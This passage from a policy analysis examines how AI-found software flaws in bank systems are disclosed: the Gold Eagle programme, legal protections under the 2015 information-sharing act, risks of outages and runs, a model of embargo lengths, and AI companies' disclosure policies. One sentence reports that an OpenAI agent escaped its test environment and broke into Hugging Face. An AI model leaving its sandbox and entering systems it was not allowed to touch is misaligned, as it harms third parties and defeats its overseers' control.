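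The most likely bottleneck is CERT/CC. Moussouris says it lacks the analysts for a programme of this size, and that reports could wait weeks or months for review. Gold Eagle's automated screening might reduce the load, but it also makes it easier to submit thousands of reports. A finder who reports a severe flaw in bank software to Gold Eagle should therefore tell the maker too. CISA itself calls the programme a supplement to what companies and researchers already do.

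The Linux Foundation (Akrites), Chainguard (Athena), and IBM and Red Hat (Lightwell) have also started their own coordination projects. Lorenc hopes they can all work together. He expects that every flaw will need a flowchart showing whom to tell and in what order, but nobody has published one.

### A store of unfixed flaws

Gold Eagle and VINCE collect unpatched flaws, which gives spies and criminals a reason to attack them. Moussouris calls the collection a "bug jackpot" because one break-in could reveal weaknesses in a thousand organisations' software.

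Banks already doubted that the government could protect their data. In June 2025 their trade associations complained about security at the regulators, citing recently disclosed incidents at the Treasury and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), according to SIFMA's *Joint Trades Regulator Data Security Letter* (2025). The trade groups have an interest in handing over less data, but the breaches were real. Raw Story's *'Absolutely terrifying' mindset running Treasury tech laid bare by massive hack* (2026) covers another at the Treasury. Moussouris notes that some of CISA's cloud access keys sat in a public code repository for six months.

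None of this shows that VINCE is insecure, and because Carnegie Mellon operates it, an intruder in the Treasury's network would not automatically have access to it. But the government has not explained who can see reports inside Gold Eagle. Until it does, a cautious sender could describe the flaw in enough detail for the maker to find it but leave out any working exploit.

### What the 2015 act protects

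The main legal protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency CISA. Congress passed it because companies feared being sued for telling the government or each other about threats. It protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", which it defines to include security vulnerabilities, so a flaw counts even if nobody has exploited it.

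| What a bank might fear | What the act provides | Where the protection stops |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit for sharing the information | Courts must dismiss suits over sharing that follows the act | It does not cover a suit over harm that the flaw causes |
| An antitrust claim | Competitors may exchange information about threats and help each other with defences | It does not permit price-fixing or boycotts |
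| A public-records request | The government's copy is exempt | The bank's own copy can still come out in a lawsuit |
| Loss of legal privilege | Giving a document to the government does not waive privilege | It does not make an ordinary technical report privileged |
| Enforcement by a regulator | Governments may not use what they receive to regulate a company's "lawful activities" | A regulator can act on what it learns in other ways |

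The protections come with conditions. A sender must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. To be protected from lawsuits over information sent electronically to the government, it generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's process, although a regulated firm may also talk to its own federal regulator. The act also does not override contracts, so a bank that has promised a supplier to keep flaws in the supplier's product confidential needs the supplier's agreement before reporting one.

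### Is the act in force?

The cyber information-sharing act is in force as of 5 December 2026, with six days left. It first lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it for short periods, let it lapse again and then extended it to 30 September 2026, about eleven weeks after Gold Eagle opened. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 1 September, in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, that a stopgap funding bill had moved the expiry date to 11 December. In late November, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave that date.

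*Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that thirty-five industry groups are pressing for renewal. Banks and utilities want the protections to last until 2035, and the groups hope to attach a ten-year renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The obstacle in the Senate is that Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

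If the act lapsed, it would still cover sharing that took place while it was in force. A bank that properly reported a flaw on 10 December would keep its protection, but one that sent the same report on 12 December might have none. A lapse would also weaken Gold Eagle, which the administration says depends on the act. A senior official told reporters in July that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

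### Could a report reach a regulator or a plaintiff?

Two days after the launch, a cybersecurity lawyer warned that sending vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*).

The regulatory worry arises because a national bank that reports an unpatched flaw to Gold Eagle is sending it to the Treasury, which houses the bank's own supervisor, the OCC. The 2015 act should stop the OCC from penalising the bank based on that report. But the act protects only "lawful activities", so the protection could be disputed if the bank broke a rule by taking too long to fix the flaw. An examiner may also find the same flaw in the bank's internal records, which the act does not bar the examiner from using.

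Lawsuits are probably the larger risk. Suppose a bank reports a flaw in August, leaves it unpatched, and in November thieves use it to take customers' data. The customers cannot sue the bank for reporting the flaw, but they can sue over the three-month delay, and their lawyers will ask for every document that shows when the bank knew. The bank would have much the same problem if it had told nobody, since its own scanner keeps a dated log. New York's case against First American relied on such an internal record. A report to Gold Eagle adds one more dated document, which could help the bank if it repaired the flaw promptly. The bank therefore gains more from keeping good records of the repair than from avoiding the report.

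The government doesn't seem to have answered the lawyer directly. The closest it has come is the official's statement that Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 act, which implies that the act's protections apply to reports. At the end of July, K&L Gates found no official guidance on whether submissions would be kept confidential. A month later, in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, former federal security chief Shane Barney was still asking for clearer protection. He thought companies would hesitate most to report flaws that had no fix yet, which are the ones Gold Eagle most needs to hear about early.

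Banks have some alternatives. Wiley suggests that contract terms for participants could fill gaps in the act. K&L Gates points to the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which shields approved submissions from public-records requests and from regulatory use. The programme, which dates from 2002, has no expiry date, but a company must request protection when it submits the information.

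### A university in the middle

Sending reports through Carnegie Mellon makes the legal position less clear. CERT/CC belongs to the university's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre that the Pentagon sponsors. Such centres must be independent and free of conflicts of interest, and generally may not compete with private companies, so companies can give them sensitive information with less fear that it will help a rival. CERT/CC's record on this is imperfect, since in 2001 it began offering early warnings to organisations that paid for them.

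K&L Gates advises companies not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform counts as sharing with the federal government. If it doesn't, the sender may still be protected from lawsuits over the sharing, because the 2015 act also covers exchanges between private organisations. The exemption from public-records requests and the rule on legal privilege are less likely to apply, because they concern information given to the government.

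The Treasury leads Gold Eagle, but the Pentagon sponsors the institute, which can work for other agencies only within limits. The terms of the Treasury's arrangement with the institute may therefore affect how Gold Eagle operates. Senders don't know which of the institute's staff can see their reports. The institute must also fully disclose its affairs to the Pentagon, which may conflict with the secrecy a sender expects.

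The duty to the sponsor raises the question of whether the NSA could use reported flaws for spying, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon and has kept some zero-days to spy on foreign networks. Nothing suggests that it has used a Gold Eagle report this way. But a foreign bank or software maker may want a promise that it won't, and the launch announcement contains none. The government could settle most of the questions in this section by publishing two or three pages of terms.

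### Protection for finders

The 2015 act protects sharing a flaw but not the methods used to find it. Someone who probes a bank's website without permission may have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, whatever they do with the result.

The Justice Department softened this in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors to decline charges under that law for good-faith security research. This means testing that aims to improve security and takes care to avoid harm. K&L Gates lists the limits of the policy:

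- It is guidance to prosecutors and gives a finder no right to enforce in court.
- It does not stop a bank or software company from suing.
- It does not affect state laws against hacking.
- Any administration can change it.

An AI company that runs a model on open source code on its own machines hardly needs the policy, because it doesn't enter anyone else's system. The policy matters much more to an independent researcher who tests a bank's live service. It is unclear how the policy would apply if a model left its test environment and broke into a real company, as OpenAI's agent did at Hugging Face in July, since nobody would have meant to test that company.

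Permission from the bank is better protection than the policy, because the hacking law punishes access without authorisation. Many companies publish a disclosure policy that sets out which systems outsiders may test, and promise not to sue those who follow it. Some also pay for valid reports. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a June letter to Bessent that presented such programmes as a way to use attackers' AI tools for defence. On 15 July, the day after Gold Eagle's launch, CISA, the NSA and agencies in Britain, Japan and the Netherlands issued a guide to setting one up, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (CISA, 2026). Moussouris complains that the guide leaves out the standard on how an organisation should handle the reports it receives. A bank that invites outsiders to look for flaws needs staff to fix what they find,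 or the reports will mainly serve as evidence that the bank knew about the flaws.

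## Could disclosing a flaw set off a run or an outage?

An outage is a more realistic danger than a run. Attackers have often broken into firms through flaws that were already public, and one faulty update has crashed computers at companies around the world on the same day. No known bank run began with news of a software flaw that nobody had exploited. Economists have modelled runs and payment failures that begin with a cyberattack, but an attack is a much bigger shock than the news that one is possible.

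News of a flaw could spread harm in four ways.

| How harm spreads | Best evidence | How solid it is |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers learn of the flaw and use it before banks patch | Break-ins at Equifax and at ICBC's US arm, both after a patch was out | Strong |
| Many banks patch at once and something breaks | The CrowdStrike update of 2024; faulty processor patches in 2018 | Strong for outages in general, but no such patch has yet stopped many banks |
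| Depositors or trading partners pull back from a bank | Modest deposit losses after attacks; the isolation of ICBC's US arm; models | Fair after an attack, conjecture after disclosure alone |
| Someone trades on the news | Muddy Waters' bet against a medical-device maker in 2016 | Strong that it happens, conjecture that it could endanger a bank |

### Attackers learn of the flaw

A frontier model can help attackers turn a patch into an exploit in less than a day, so a bank that is slow to install the patch is soon exposed. Disclosing a flaw can therefore endanger banks that patch slowly, even as it protects those that patch quickly.

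The Equifax attackers entered through a flaw that had been public for about two months. In November 2023, ransomware criminals hit ICBC Financial Services, the New York arm of China's largest bank. Security researchers think the criminals entered through a flaw in Citrix network equipment that could have been patched four weeks earlier.

These cases show that late patching is dangerous, but not that disclosure made the attacks possible. Some criminals were using the Citrix flaw before Citrix announced it. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reports that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation has shortened markedly in recent years. The share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of disclosure has risen sharply, so embargoes protect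 banks less than they used to.

The risk also depends on what the news contains. A general statement gives an attacker no useful details, and an attacker who learned the name of the payments package that 40 banks run would still need a copy of it. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) counts this as a protection, because closed, specialist financial software is harder to target than open source code. But the IMF expects that protection to erode quickly as capable models spread and leak.

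### Many banks patch at once

When a severe flaw becomes public, every bank that runs the software has reason to install the patch within the same few days. If the patch is faulty, their systems may all fail at once.

The faulty CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024 shows how fast an outage can happen. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and the ESRB describes the outage as the largest operational incident in history. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Some banks' customers lost access to their accounts, although the main payment and clearing systems largely kept running.

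The CrowdStrike outage is an imperfect comparison for a security patch. The update that caused it was a routine file that helped CrowdStrike's software recognise attacks, and it went to customers' machines without any testing on their side. A bank's usual patch tests would have caught a crash like that one. The comparison is closer if banks cut their testing short to patch before attackers exploit the flaw.

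A better precedent is the repair of Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in the processors inside most computers. The makers had planned to disclose the flaws on 9 January 2018, but the news leaked and they disclosed them six days early. Microsoft then paused its patch for some computers with AMD processors because it stopped them from starting. Later that month Intel told customers to stop installing its own fix, which was making computers restart unexpectedly. No large bank is known to have suffered a serious outage, partly because the flaws were hard to exploit and firms could wait to patch.

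Banks may not be able to wait next time. The ESRB warns of "unpatchable time windows", in which a firm would have to develop, test and install a patch faster than an attacker could create an exploit. Banks could reduce the danger of a faulty patch by installing it in waves, so that the first few discover any problem before the rest install it. The banks in the last wave would stay exposed to attack for longer and would have to trust the earlier ones to report faults promptly.

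### How one bank's outage spreads

The clearest estimate of what an outage could do comes from *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020), by Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It uses records of 2018 payments through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks. Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day that year, and the five most active banks sent close to half of it.

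Their simulation works as follows:

1. One of the five most active banks loses the ability to send payments for a full day. It can still receive them, because Fedwire credits its account automatically.
2. Money flows into that bank and doesn't come out, so the banks that expected payments from it run short.
3. The economists count another bank as impaired if its reserves at the end of the day fall far enough below their usual level.

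On average, 6% of the other institutions became impaired. They were mostly large, and together they held about 38% of bank assets, excluding those of the attacked bank.

The economists then simulated banks protecting themselves by holding back payments. This only slightly increased the number of impaired banks, but the withheld payments approached the value of an average day's US economic output. They also simulated the failure of a shared technology supplier with several large and medium-sized clients, which impaired banks holding 60% of assets on average. When the outage at one large bank lasted five days, the total shortfall grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth, about a fifth of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet at the time.

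The payment data are real, but the responses of the banks and the Federal Reserve are assumed. In the basic version, the other banks carry on as normal and the Federal Reserve does nothing. In practice it would probably lend, as it did in 1985, when a software failure left the Bank of New York unable to deliver securities it had promised. The bank borrowed $23 billion, which kept the failure from becoming a wider crisis.

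The simulation is about a cyberattack, but other banks would run short of cash in the same way if a bad patch stopped a large bank from paying. A bad patch should be easier to recover from, since the bank can usually remove it within hours, while corrupted records could take days to rebuild. A bank can also schedule a patch for a weekend, when Fedwire is closed. The worst case would be an emergency patch that fails in the middle of a business day, in software that several of the largest banks share.

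### Depositors and trading partners pull back

*Cyber Runs* (Duffie and Younger, 2019) describes how a cyberattack might become a bank run. In its scenario, an attack on Bank A locks some customers out of their accounts. Large depositors who still have access, mainly companies and investment funds that need their cash every day, withdraw it while they can. Depositors at Bank B then fear that B is also under attack and withdraw their money too, even if B is safe. Lenders who normally renew B's overnight loans may also stop.

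Duffie and Younger tested this against late-2018 figures for twelve US banking groups, each with at least $250 billion in assets. The groups held more than $2.8 trillion in deposits from companies and institutions, and the economists treated all of it as withdrawable. Regulators require banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress, which for these groups meant losing about 24% of such deposits. The economists tried losses of 50% and 75%.

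| Institutional deposits lost over 30 days | Result for an average very large bank |
|---|---|
| 24% (the regulators' stress case) | Ample cash |
| 50% | Ample cash |
| 75% | A moderate shortfall, which the bank could cover by borrowing against its securities |

Banks that mainly hold securities for other investors were more exposed because their liquid assets covered only about half of their institutional funding, compared with around 80% at the other large banks. The paper calls its assumptions about the speed of withdrawals "highly conjectural", and the figures are eight years old, so its conclusion that the largest banks could survive a run is encouraging but far from certain.

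Duffie and Younger were more worried about payments. Depositors who fled would probably move their money into funds that hold government debt, which are safe but aren't connected to the payment system and can't handle a company's payroll. They suggested setting up an emergency payment bank that authorities could switch on when others failed.

Real withdrawals after cyberattacks have been much smaller than in these models. The IMF's *Cyber Risk* (2024) examined US banks' quarterly deposits from 2014 to 2022, following them for up to eight quarters after an attack and controlling for each bank's usual growth and for conditions that affected all banks. Attacks occurred in about 1% of the observations. It found no significant run, only modest and somewhat persistent deposit losses at smaller banks. The losses were a little larger when an attack affected more than 500 accounts or records.

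This is the best evidence on depositors, though its quarterly figures would miss money that left and returned within a few weeks. The evidence also covers only banks that suffered an incident. Nobody seems to have measured what depositors do when they learn of a flaw that attackers haven't used.

In the ICBC case, trading partners reacted faster than depositors. ICBC Financial Services settles trades in US government debt for other firms. After ransomware struck on 8 November 2023, it isolated the affected systems, and other firms disconnected from it and sent their trades elsewhere. It reportedly had to send settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. It also owed BNY Mellon, the main settlement bank for Treasury securities, a reported $9 billion, far more than its own capital, until its Chinese parent put in money. The Treasury market kept working because other firms could take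 over the trades, but few could have taken over BNY Mellon's role.

Depositors have less reason to leave a bank with an unexploited flaw than one that has been attacked, because nothing has happened to their money. But leaving would be easier, because the bank's systems still work. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that a bank whose payments are down can't pay out to anyone, which weakens the incentive to be first in the queue. That incentive isn't weakened in the same way at a bank that is only vulnerable.

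Experience so far suggests that depositors ignore news of flaws. No run followed the disclosure of Heartbleed in 2014 or of the Log4j flaw in 2021. In April 2026 the news that the Treasury Secretary had summoned bank chiefs to discuss Mythos didn't cause one, and neither did Bank of America's disclosure that it had hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws. But none of these cases involved a credible report that a particular bank had an unfixed flaw in the system that records its deposits, so they don't show how depositors would react to one.

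Large depositors can withdraw their money quickly. In March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day after news of losses on its investments. Six Harvard professors argue that large uninsured deposits, technology and social media have made runs "more rapid and violent than ever before", according to Axios' *Here's how to prevent the next bank run* (2024). Silicon Valley Bank was in financial trouble, so its collapse shows how fast a run can go once it starts, but not whether a software flaw could start one.

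### Someone trades on the news

In August 2016 Muddy Waters, a US investment firm, announced that pacemakers and other heart devices made by St. Jude Medical had security flaws. The firm had already bet that the company's shares would fall. MedSec, a small security company, had found the flaws and taken them to Muddy Waters without first telling St. Jude. MedSec's pay depended partly on how much the bet earned. St. Jude's shares closed about 5% lower that day.

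MedSec said St. Jude had a history of neglecting security and would have ignored a private report. St. Jude denied the claims and sued, and University of Michigan researchers questioned some of the evidence. In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed that flaws in patients' home transmitters could let an attacker interfere with the implanted device, and St. Jude released a patch. Muddy Waters was partly right, but patients knew about the danger for more than four months before St. Jude fixed it.

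American law doesn't clearly forbid a finder from trading on a flaw before it is disclosed. Insider trading generally means trading on secret information in breach of a duty, and a finder who does its own research usually owes the company no such duty, though an employee does. Jun Ying, a senior technology manager at Equifax, sold shares worth about $950,000 after working out that the company had been breached, and in 2019 a court sentenced him to four months in prison. The law professors Joshua Mitts and Eric Talley found that options bets against companies tended to rise before the companies announced data breaches, which suggests that others trade on secret knowledge of breaches without getting caught.

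Short selling a company's shares and then publishing a flaw in its software could hurt a bank more than a device maker, because depositors watch share prices. If a bank's shares fell on a report of an open flaw, large depositors might take the fall as a sign of trouble and withdraw their money. The short seller would also profit from publishing before the patch and from making the flaw sound as bad as possible. Nobody is known to have done this to a systemically important bank, so the link from trading to a run is conjecture. But the number of people who know about unpatched flaws in financial software, and could trade on them, has grown quickly in 2026.

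### Official warnings concern attacks more than disclosure

In a May 2026 analysis, the IMF described cyber risk as a possible shock to the whole economy. It said that if attackers hit several institutions at once, payments could fail, confidence could fall, and firms short of cash might have to sell assets at distressed prices. Adrian and colleagues developed the argument a month later. They think AI is dangerous mainly because it lets attackers exploit the same weakness at many firms within a short time, and less because it creates new kinds of attack. They want authorities to run exercises that combine a technical outage with its financial effects, such as a shortage of cash. Neither analysis estimates how likely such an event is.

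There is some evidence that shared suppliers spread outages. A ransomware attack on one cloud provider in 2023 caused simultaneous outages at 60 US credit unions, according to Blueprint's *Rising cyber threats pose serious concerns for financial stability*, a reprint of an IMF article. Credit unions are small, and the outages did not threaten the financial system. An attack on a provider that serves the largest banks would be more serious, and the New York economists' simulation gives a rough idea of how large the effects could be.

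The ESRB's July report includes three hypothetical scenarios, in order of severity. The ESRB offers them as aids to discussion and assigns no probability to any of them.

- **Gradual loss of trust.** Criminals use AI models to attack small banks, crypto companies and other financial firms. Authorities have to wind down or restructure one bank, and several crypto companies suffer catastrophic losses. Customers of small banks move their money to larger ones, and rating agencies then downgrade the small banks, which drives out more money.
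- **Long-term spying.** Foreign intelligence services get into most large EU banks and financial authorities within three months and stay hidden. Everything keeps working, but EU banks slowly lose business to rivals that know their plans.
- **Coordinated disruption.** A hostile state attacks payment, clearing and settlement systems at the same time and runs a disinformation campaign to frighten the public. It also leaks the AI model so that criminals can join in. The damage to the EU's financial system is severe and lasting.

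None of these scenarios begins with a finder disclosing a flaw. The scenario of gradual lost trust suggests that a run might be slow and hit a whole class of banks, which fits the IMF's finding that smaller banks lose deposits after attacks. In the scenario of coordinated disruption, false information causes part of the damage, so an exaggerated report of a real flaw would be useful to such a campaign.

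Andrew Bailey's letter to the G20, which the Financial Stability Board published on 31 August, also focuses on attacks. Bailey warned that frontier AI could undermine confidence across the market. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes him as saying that the concentration of technology suppliers makes this worse. He also expected more vulnerabilities and faster patching, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026).

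The letter also considers the state of the markets that a cyber shock would hit. Bailey pointed to high share prices, especially for AI companies, and to the growing use of borrowed money to buy shares. Regulation Tomorrow reports his warning that a large shock, or several together, could set off a number of these weaknesses at once. An outage that would barely move markets in a calm year could then force heavily indebted investors to sell. The argument is reasonable but untested, because no cyber incident has yet coincided with a market crash.

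### Does secrecy make banks safer?

The case for secrecy is strongest before a patch exists. Publishing the details at that stage helps attackers immediately, while most users can do little with them. Secrecy also avoids drawing the attention of depositors and speculators to a particular bank.

But keeping a flaw secret leaves firms exposed that could have protected themselves. A bank that knows about a flaw can often limit the danger before there is a patch. The people who decide whether to warn others are also biased towards silence, because a software maker or bank bears the embarrassment of a warning while most of the benefit goes to others. Adrian and colleagues argue more generally that firms' private incentives may produce less security than the financial system needs.

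Secrecy also leaves room for rumour. On 27 June 2014, depositors ran on First Investment Bank, Bulgaria's largest domestically owned bank, after phishing emails falsely claimed it was short of cash. The run, which Duffie and Younger mention, involved no software flaw. Depositors were already nervous because the authorities were dealing with the failure of another bank. If a real flaw leaked in similar conditions, the bank and its supervisor would have to confirm what was true while denying the exaggerations.

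Eisenbach and colleagues explain that vague news can be worse than precise news, because people who hear that some bank is in trouble, but not which one, may withdraw from several sound banks to be safe. Authorities could name the affected banks or certify that important ones are unaffected. However, Eisenbach and colleagues caution, citing earlier research, that information alone may not stop a panic. Certifying banks is also hard with a software flaw, since the supervisor may not know which banks run the component.

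Finally, secrecy makes trading on a flaw profitable. An embargo that lasts three months and includes hundreds of people gives each of them three months to trade on information the market doesn't have. Confidentiality agreements help because they create the duty that makes such trading illegal. Rules that bar staff who know of a flaw from trading in the companies it affects also help.

Separating private warnings from public ones resolves much of this conflict. Fear of a run is a poor reason to withhold a confidential warning from the 40 banks that run the payments package, because the warning doesn't go to their depositors. Telling 40 banks does, however, raise the chance that the flaw leaks to attackers. Fear of a run is a better reason not to publicly name a bank that is still vulnerable. Before the private warning goes out, each bank's supervisor can prepare for a leak by agreeing on a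 short, truthful statement with the bank and checking that it has assets ready to pledge for a central bank loan.

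## How long should a flaw stay secret, and who should hear of it in what order?

A flaw should normally stay secret until its patch is ready and the firms that need the patch most have had a few days to prepare. For years finders allowed up to 90 days for this. In November 2026 Anthropic and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, both said they would move to 30 days, because AI has made it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw in the meantime. Thirty days is a reasonable target for a maker that can meet it. For bank software that changes slowly, the exact deadline matters less than who hears about the flaw before the patch comes out, and how many days before.

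### A small model of the trade-off

While a flaw is secret, attackers may also find it, and almost nobody is defending against it. Once the patch is out, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack firms that haven't yet patched. Two formulas can be used to roughly estimate these risks.

If other people find a given flaw at a steady rate of λ (lambda) per year, the chance that somebody else has found it by the end of an embargo lasting T years is 1 − exp(−λT).

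The usual starting value for λ comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation that got access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) estimated that after a year outsiders had discovered about 5.7% of such a stockpile, which makes λ about 0.059. Nobody has published a comparable figure for 2026, so the table also includes assumed rates ten and a hundred times higher.

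| Embargo | Chance of a second finder at RAND's rate | At ten times that rate | At a hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.5% | 5% | 38% |
| 45 days | 0.7% | 7% | 51% |
| 60 days | 1.0% | 9% | 62% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |

The second formula covers the period after the patch comes out. If firms install it at a steady rate μ (mu) per day, the share still unpatched after t days is exp(−μt). If we also assume that half of them patch within 30 days, μ is about 0.023. If attackers need two weeks to build an exploit, 72% of firms are still unpatched when it is ready, compared with 98% if attackers need one day.

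Those percentages don't measure how long each firm stays vulnerable. Averaged over all firms, the time between the exploit arriving and the firm installing the patch is exp(−μt)/μ days.

| Time to build an exploit | Half of firms patch within 30 days | Half of firms patch within 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 22 days | 60% unpatched; 26 days' average exposure | 11% unpatched; 1 day |
| 14 days | 72%; 31 days | 25%; 3 days |
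| 1 day | 98%; 42 days | 91%; 9 days |

Fast exploits hurt every firm, but the proportional increase in exposure is largest for fast patchers, because they used to be nearly safe. Even so, in the one-day row, a firm in the quicker group is exposed for 9 days on average, compared with 42 for a firm in the slower group. A bank can also change how fast it patches, but not how fast an attacker moves.

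The harm from an embargo can also be measured in days of exposure. If the second finder is an attacker who strikes at once, a firm's average exposure before the patch exists is T − (1 − exp(−λT))/λ days, with λ now counted per day. A 90-day embargo adds 0.6 days of exposure at RAND's rate, 6 days at ten times that rate and 42 days at a hundred times. A 30-day embargo adds 0.1, 0.7 and 6 days. So if RAND's rate still held, nearly all the danger would come after the patch, and the choice between 30 and 90 days would matter little. At a hundred times the rate, a 90-day embargo would do as much harm as a month of slow patching.

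### Which inputs are realistic?

RAND's rate was probably too low for this purpose even when it was new, because it counts only flaws that outsiders found and disclosed. It omits flaws found by people who kept quiet, as a criminal would. The rate also varies over time. CyberScoop notes that the overlap was still only 40% after 14 years, whereas a constant 5.7% a year would have produced 56%.

Second finds used to be much more common among flaws that researchers reported to software makers, at 15% to 20% within a year. For Google's Android system, the share was 14% within 60 days, 20% within 90 and just over 21% within 120. Second finds therefore cluster in the first few months, perhaps because researchers pick up the same new tool or idea at the same time, and this makes trimming the end of a long embargo less useful. Cutting an embargo from 120 days to 90 would have avoided second finds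 for about one in every hundred Android flaws, while cutting it from 90 to 60 would have avoided them for about six in every hundred.

AI models will probably make the bunching worse, since two teams that run similar models on the same code will often get similar answers. The evidence for 2026 is mostly anecdotal, such as the flaws that others had found or fixed before Anthropic reported them. In the autumn, the security firms Calif and Wiz separately found the same critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no number.

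Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in programs where it once found a few a year, an increase of fifty times or more. If other people's searches have sped up as much, and the stock of undiscovered flaws hasn't grown, then λ has risen by a similar factor, which puts popular open source code somewhere between the last two columns of the first table. This is a guess based on one team's experience. For now, the rate for specialist payment software that outsiders can't easily obtain is probably much nearer to RAND's.

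A second finder may also be friendly, as Wiz was when it reported the PHP flaws and then helped with the response. If nine in ten second finders are friendly, the harm from an embargo is a tenth of the model's estimate.

Ablon and Bogart found that skilled people took a median of 22 days to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. The security company Mandiant put the average time to exploitation at 63 days in 2018–19 and five days in 2023. Silvanovich now treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, which she calls a reasonable but imperfect model, and the ESRB's figure is close to hers at well under a day. In the PHP case, however, researchers with AI help needed two weeks to turn a two-year-old bug into working exploits, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. A reasonable estimate seems to be one day for an easy flaw with a patch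 to copy from and two weeks for a hard flaw without a patch.

Attacks are also getting cheaper. Crisanto and colleagues cite an estimate that a full attack chain costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, and perhaps as little as $50 to $100 with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. They also report that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to others on the same network, so a bank that misses the patch has little time to catch the intruder.

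Patch speed is the weakest input, because banks publish no figures. The closest support for the 30-day assumption is Verizon's 2025 breach report, which gives a median of 32 days for organisations to fix flaws in internet-facing devices. But organisations fully fixed only about 54% of those flaws during the year. A steady rate with a 30-day half-life would leave practically no firm unpatched after a year, so the formula underestimates how many firms stay unpatched. Those firms will be exposed whatever the finder decides about secrecy.

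### What the AI companies promise

The disclosure rules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google matter most to banks, because these companies' models and researchers find so many of the flaws. Anthropic sets out its rules in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) and *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, OpenAI in *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), and Google's Project Zero team in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

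| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google's Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | 90 days; from 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest | No fixed period | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| If attackers already use the flaw | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish without the maker's consent | 7 days |
| Room for delay | 14 more days if the maker is making progress; longer for infrastructure and technical standards | Unlimited | Rare exceptions, five in 12 years |
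| Full details after a patch | From 2027, usually 30 days later | Usually when the maker agrees | On the deadline day, whenever the patch came out |
| Who else may hear early | From 2027, an outside coordinator if the maker is silent for 15 days | National response teams and CISA, even without the maker's consent | The public learns the maker, the product and the report date |

Anthropic's and Google's decisions came three days apart and rest on the same reasoning. Google is moving more slowly because the makers it consulted objected to a sudden change. They feared that attackers would learn of unfixed flaws while makers were still speeding up their fixes. They also feared that engineers would fix minor flaws that had a deadline before worse ones that didn't, and that makers who couldn't meet the deadline would stop trying.

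The companies disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Anthropic allows an extra 15 days for lesser flaws, while Silvanovich argues that the deadline should be the same for all flaws, because severity has no bearing on whether an attacker finds them. She is right about that, but the expected damage is the chance of discovery multiplied by the harm, and severe flaws do more harm. Anthropic's distinction therefore makes sense, provided that somebody grades the flaws well. Claude rates most of its own findings as severe, so it helps that Anthropic usually defers to the maintainer's grade.

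Disclosure policies also differ on how soon to publish details once a patch exists. Until November, Project Zero waited up to 30 days after a patch before publishing, so that users could install it. Silvanovich dropped this pause because attackers can work out the details from the patch, so the pause creates "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic keeps a 30-day pause. In the model, the pause helps only if it slows the attacker down. If it stretches the time to an exploit from one day to 14, average exposure falls from 42 days to 31. That could happen with criminals who have weak AI models, but the pause won't slow a well-equipped attacker.

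Anthropic has not kept strictly to its existing deadline. In June VulnCheck counted ten findings in Anthropic's public ledger that had passed 90 days without publication, with 168 more due to reach that point within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some high and critical flaws were past the deadline and still unpublished. It gave their maintainers another 30 days, after which it will publish the reports, starting in January. The new deadlines also exclude AI findings that no person has reviewed. Most of Anthropic's reports so far have gone straight to maintainers without an outside firm's check, and it is unclear how many of those have a deadline.

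OpenAI's policy is the most flexible of the three and the hardest for a bank to plan around. A flaw could stay private for a year if the maker is slow but cooperative. But it is the only policy that expressly allows the finder to tell a government agency while the maker is still working on a fix. None of the three mentions financial supervisors.

### What happens when the patch is late

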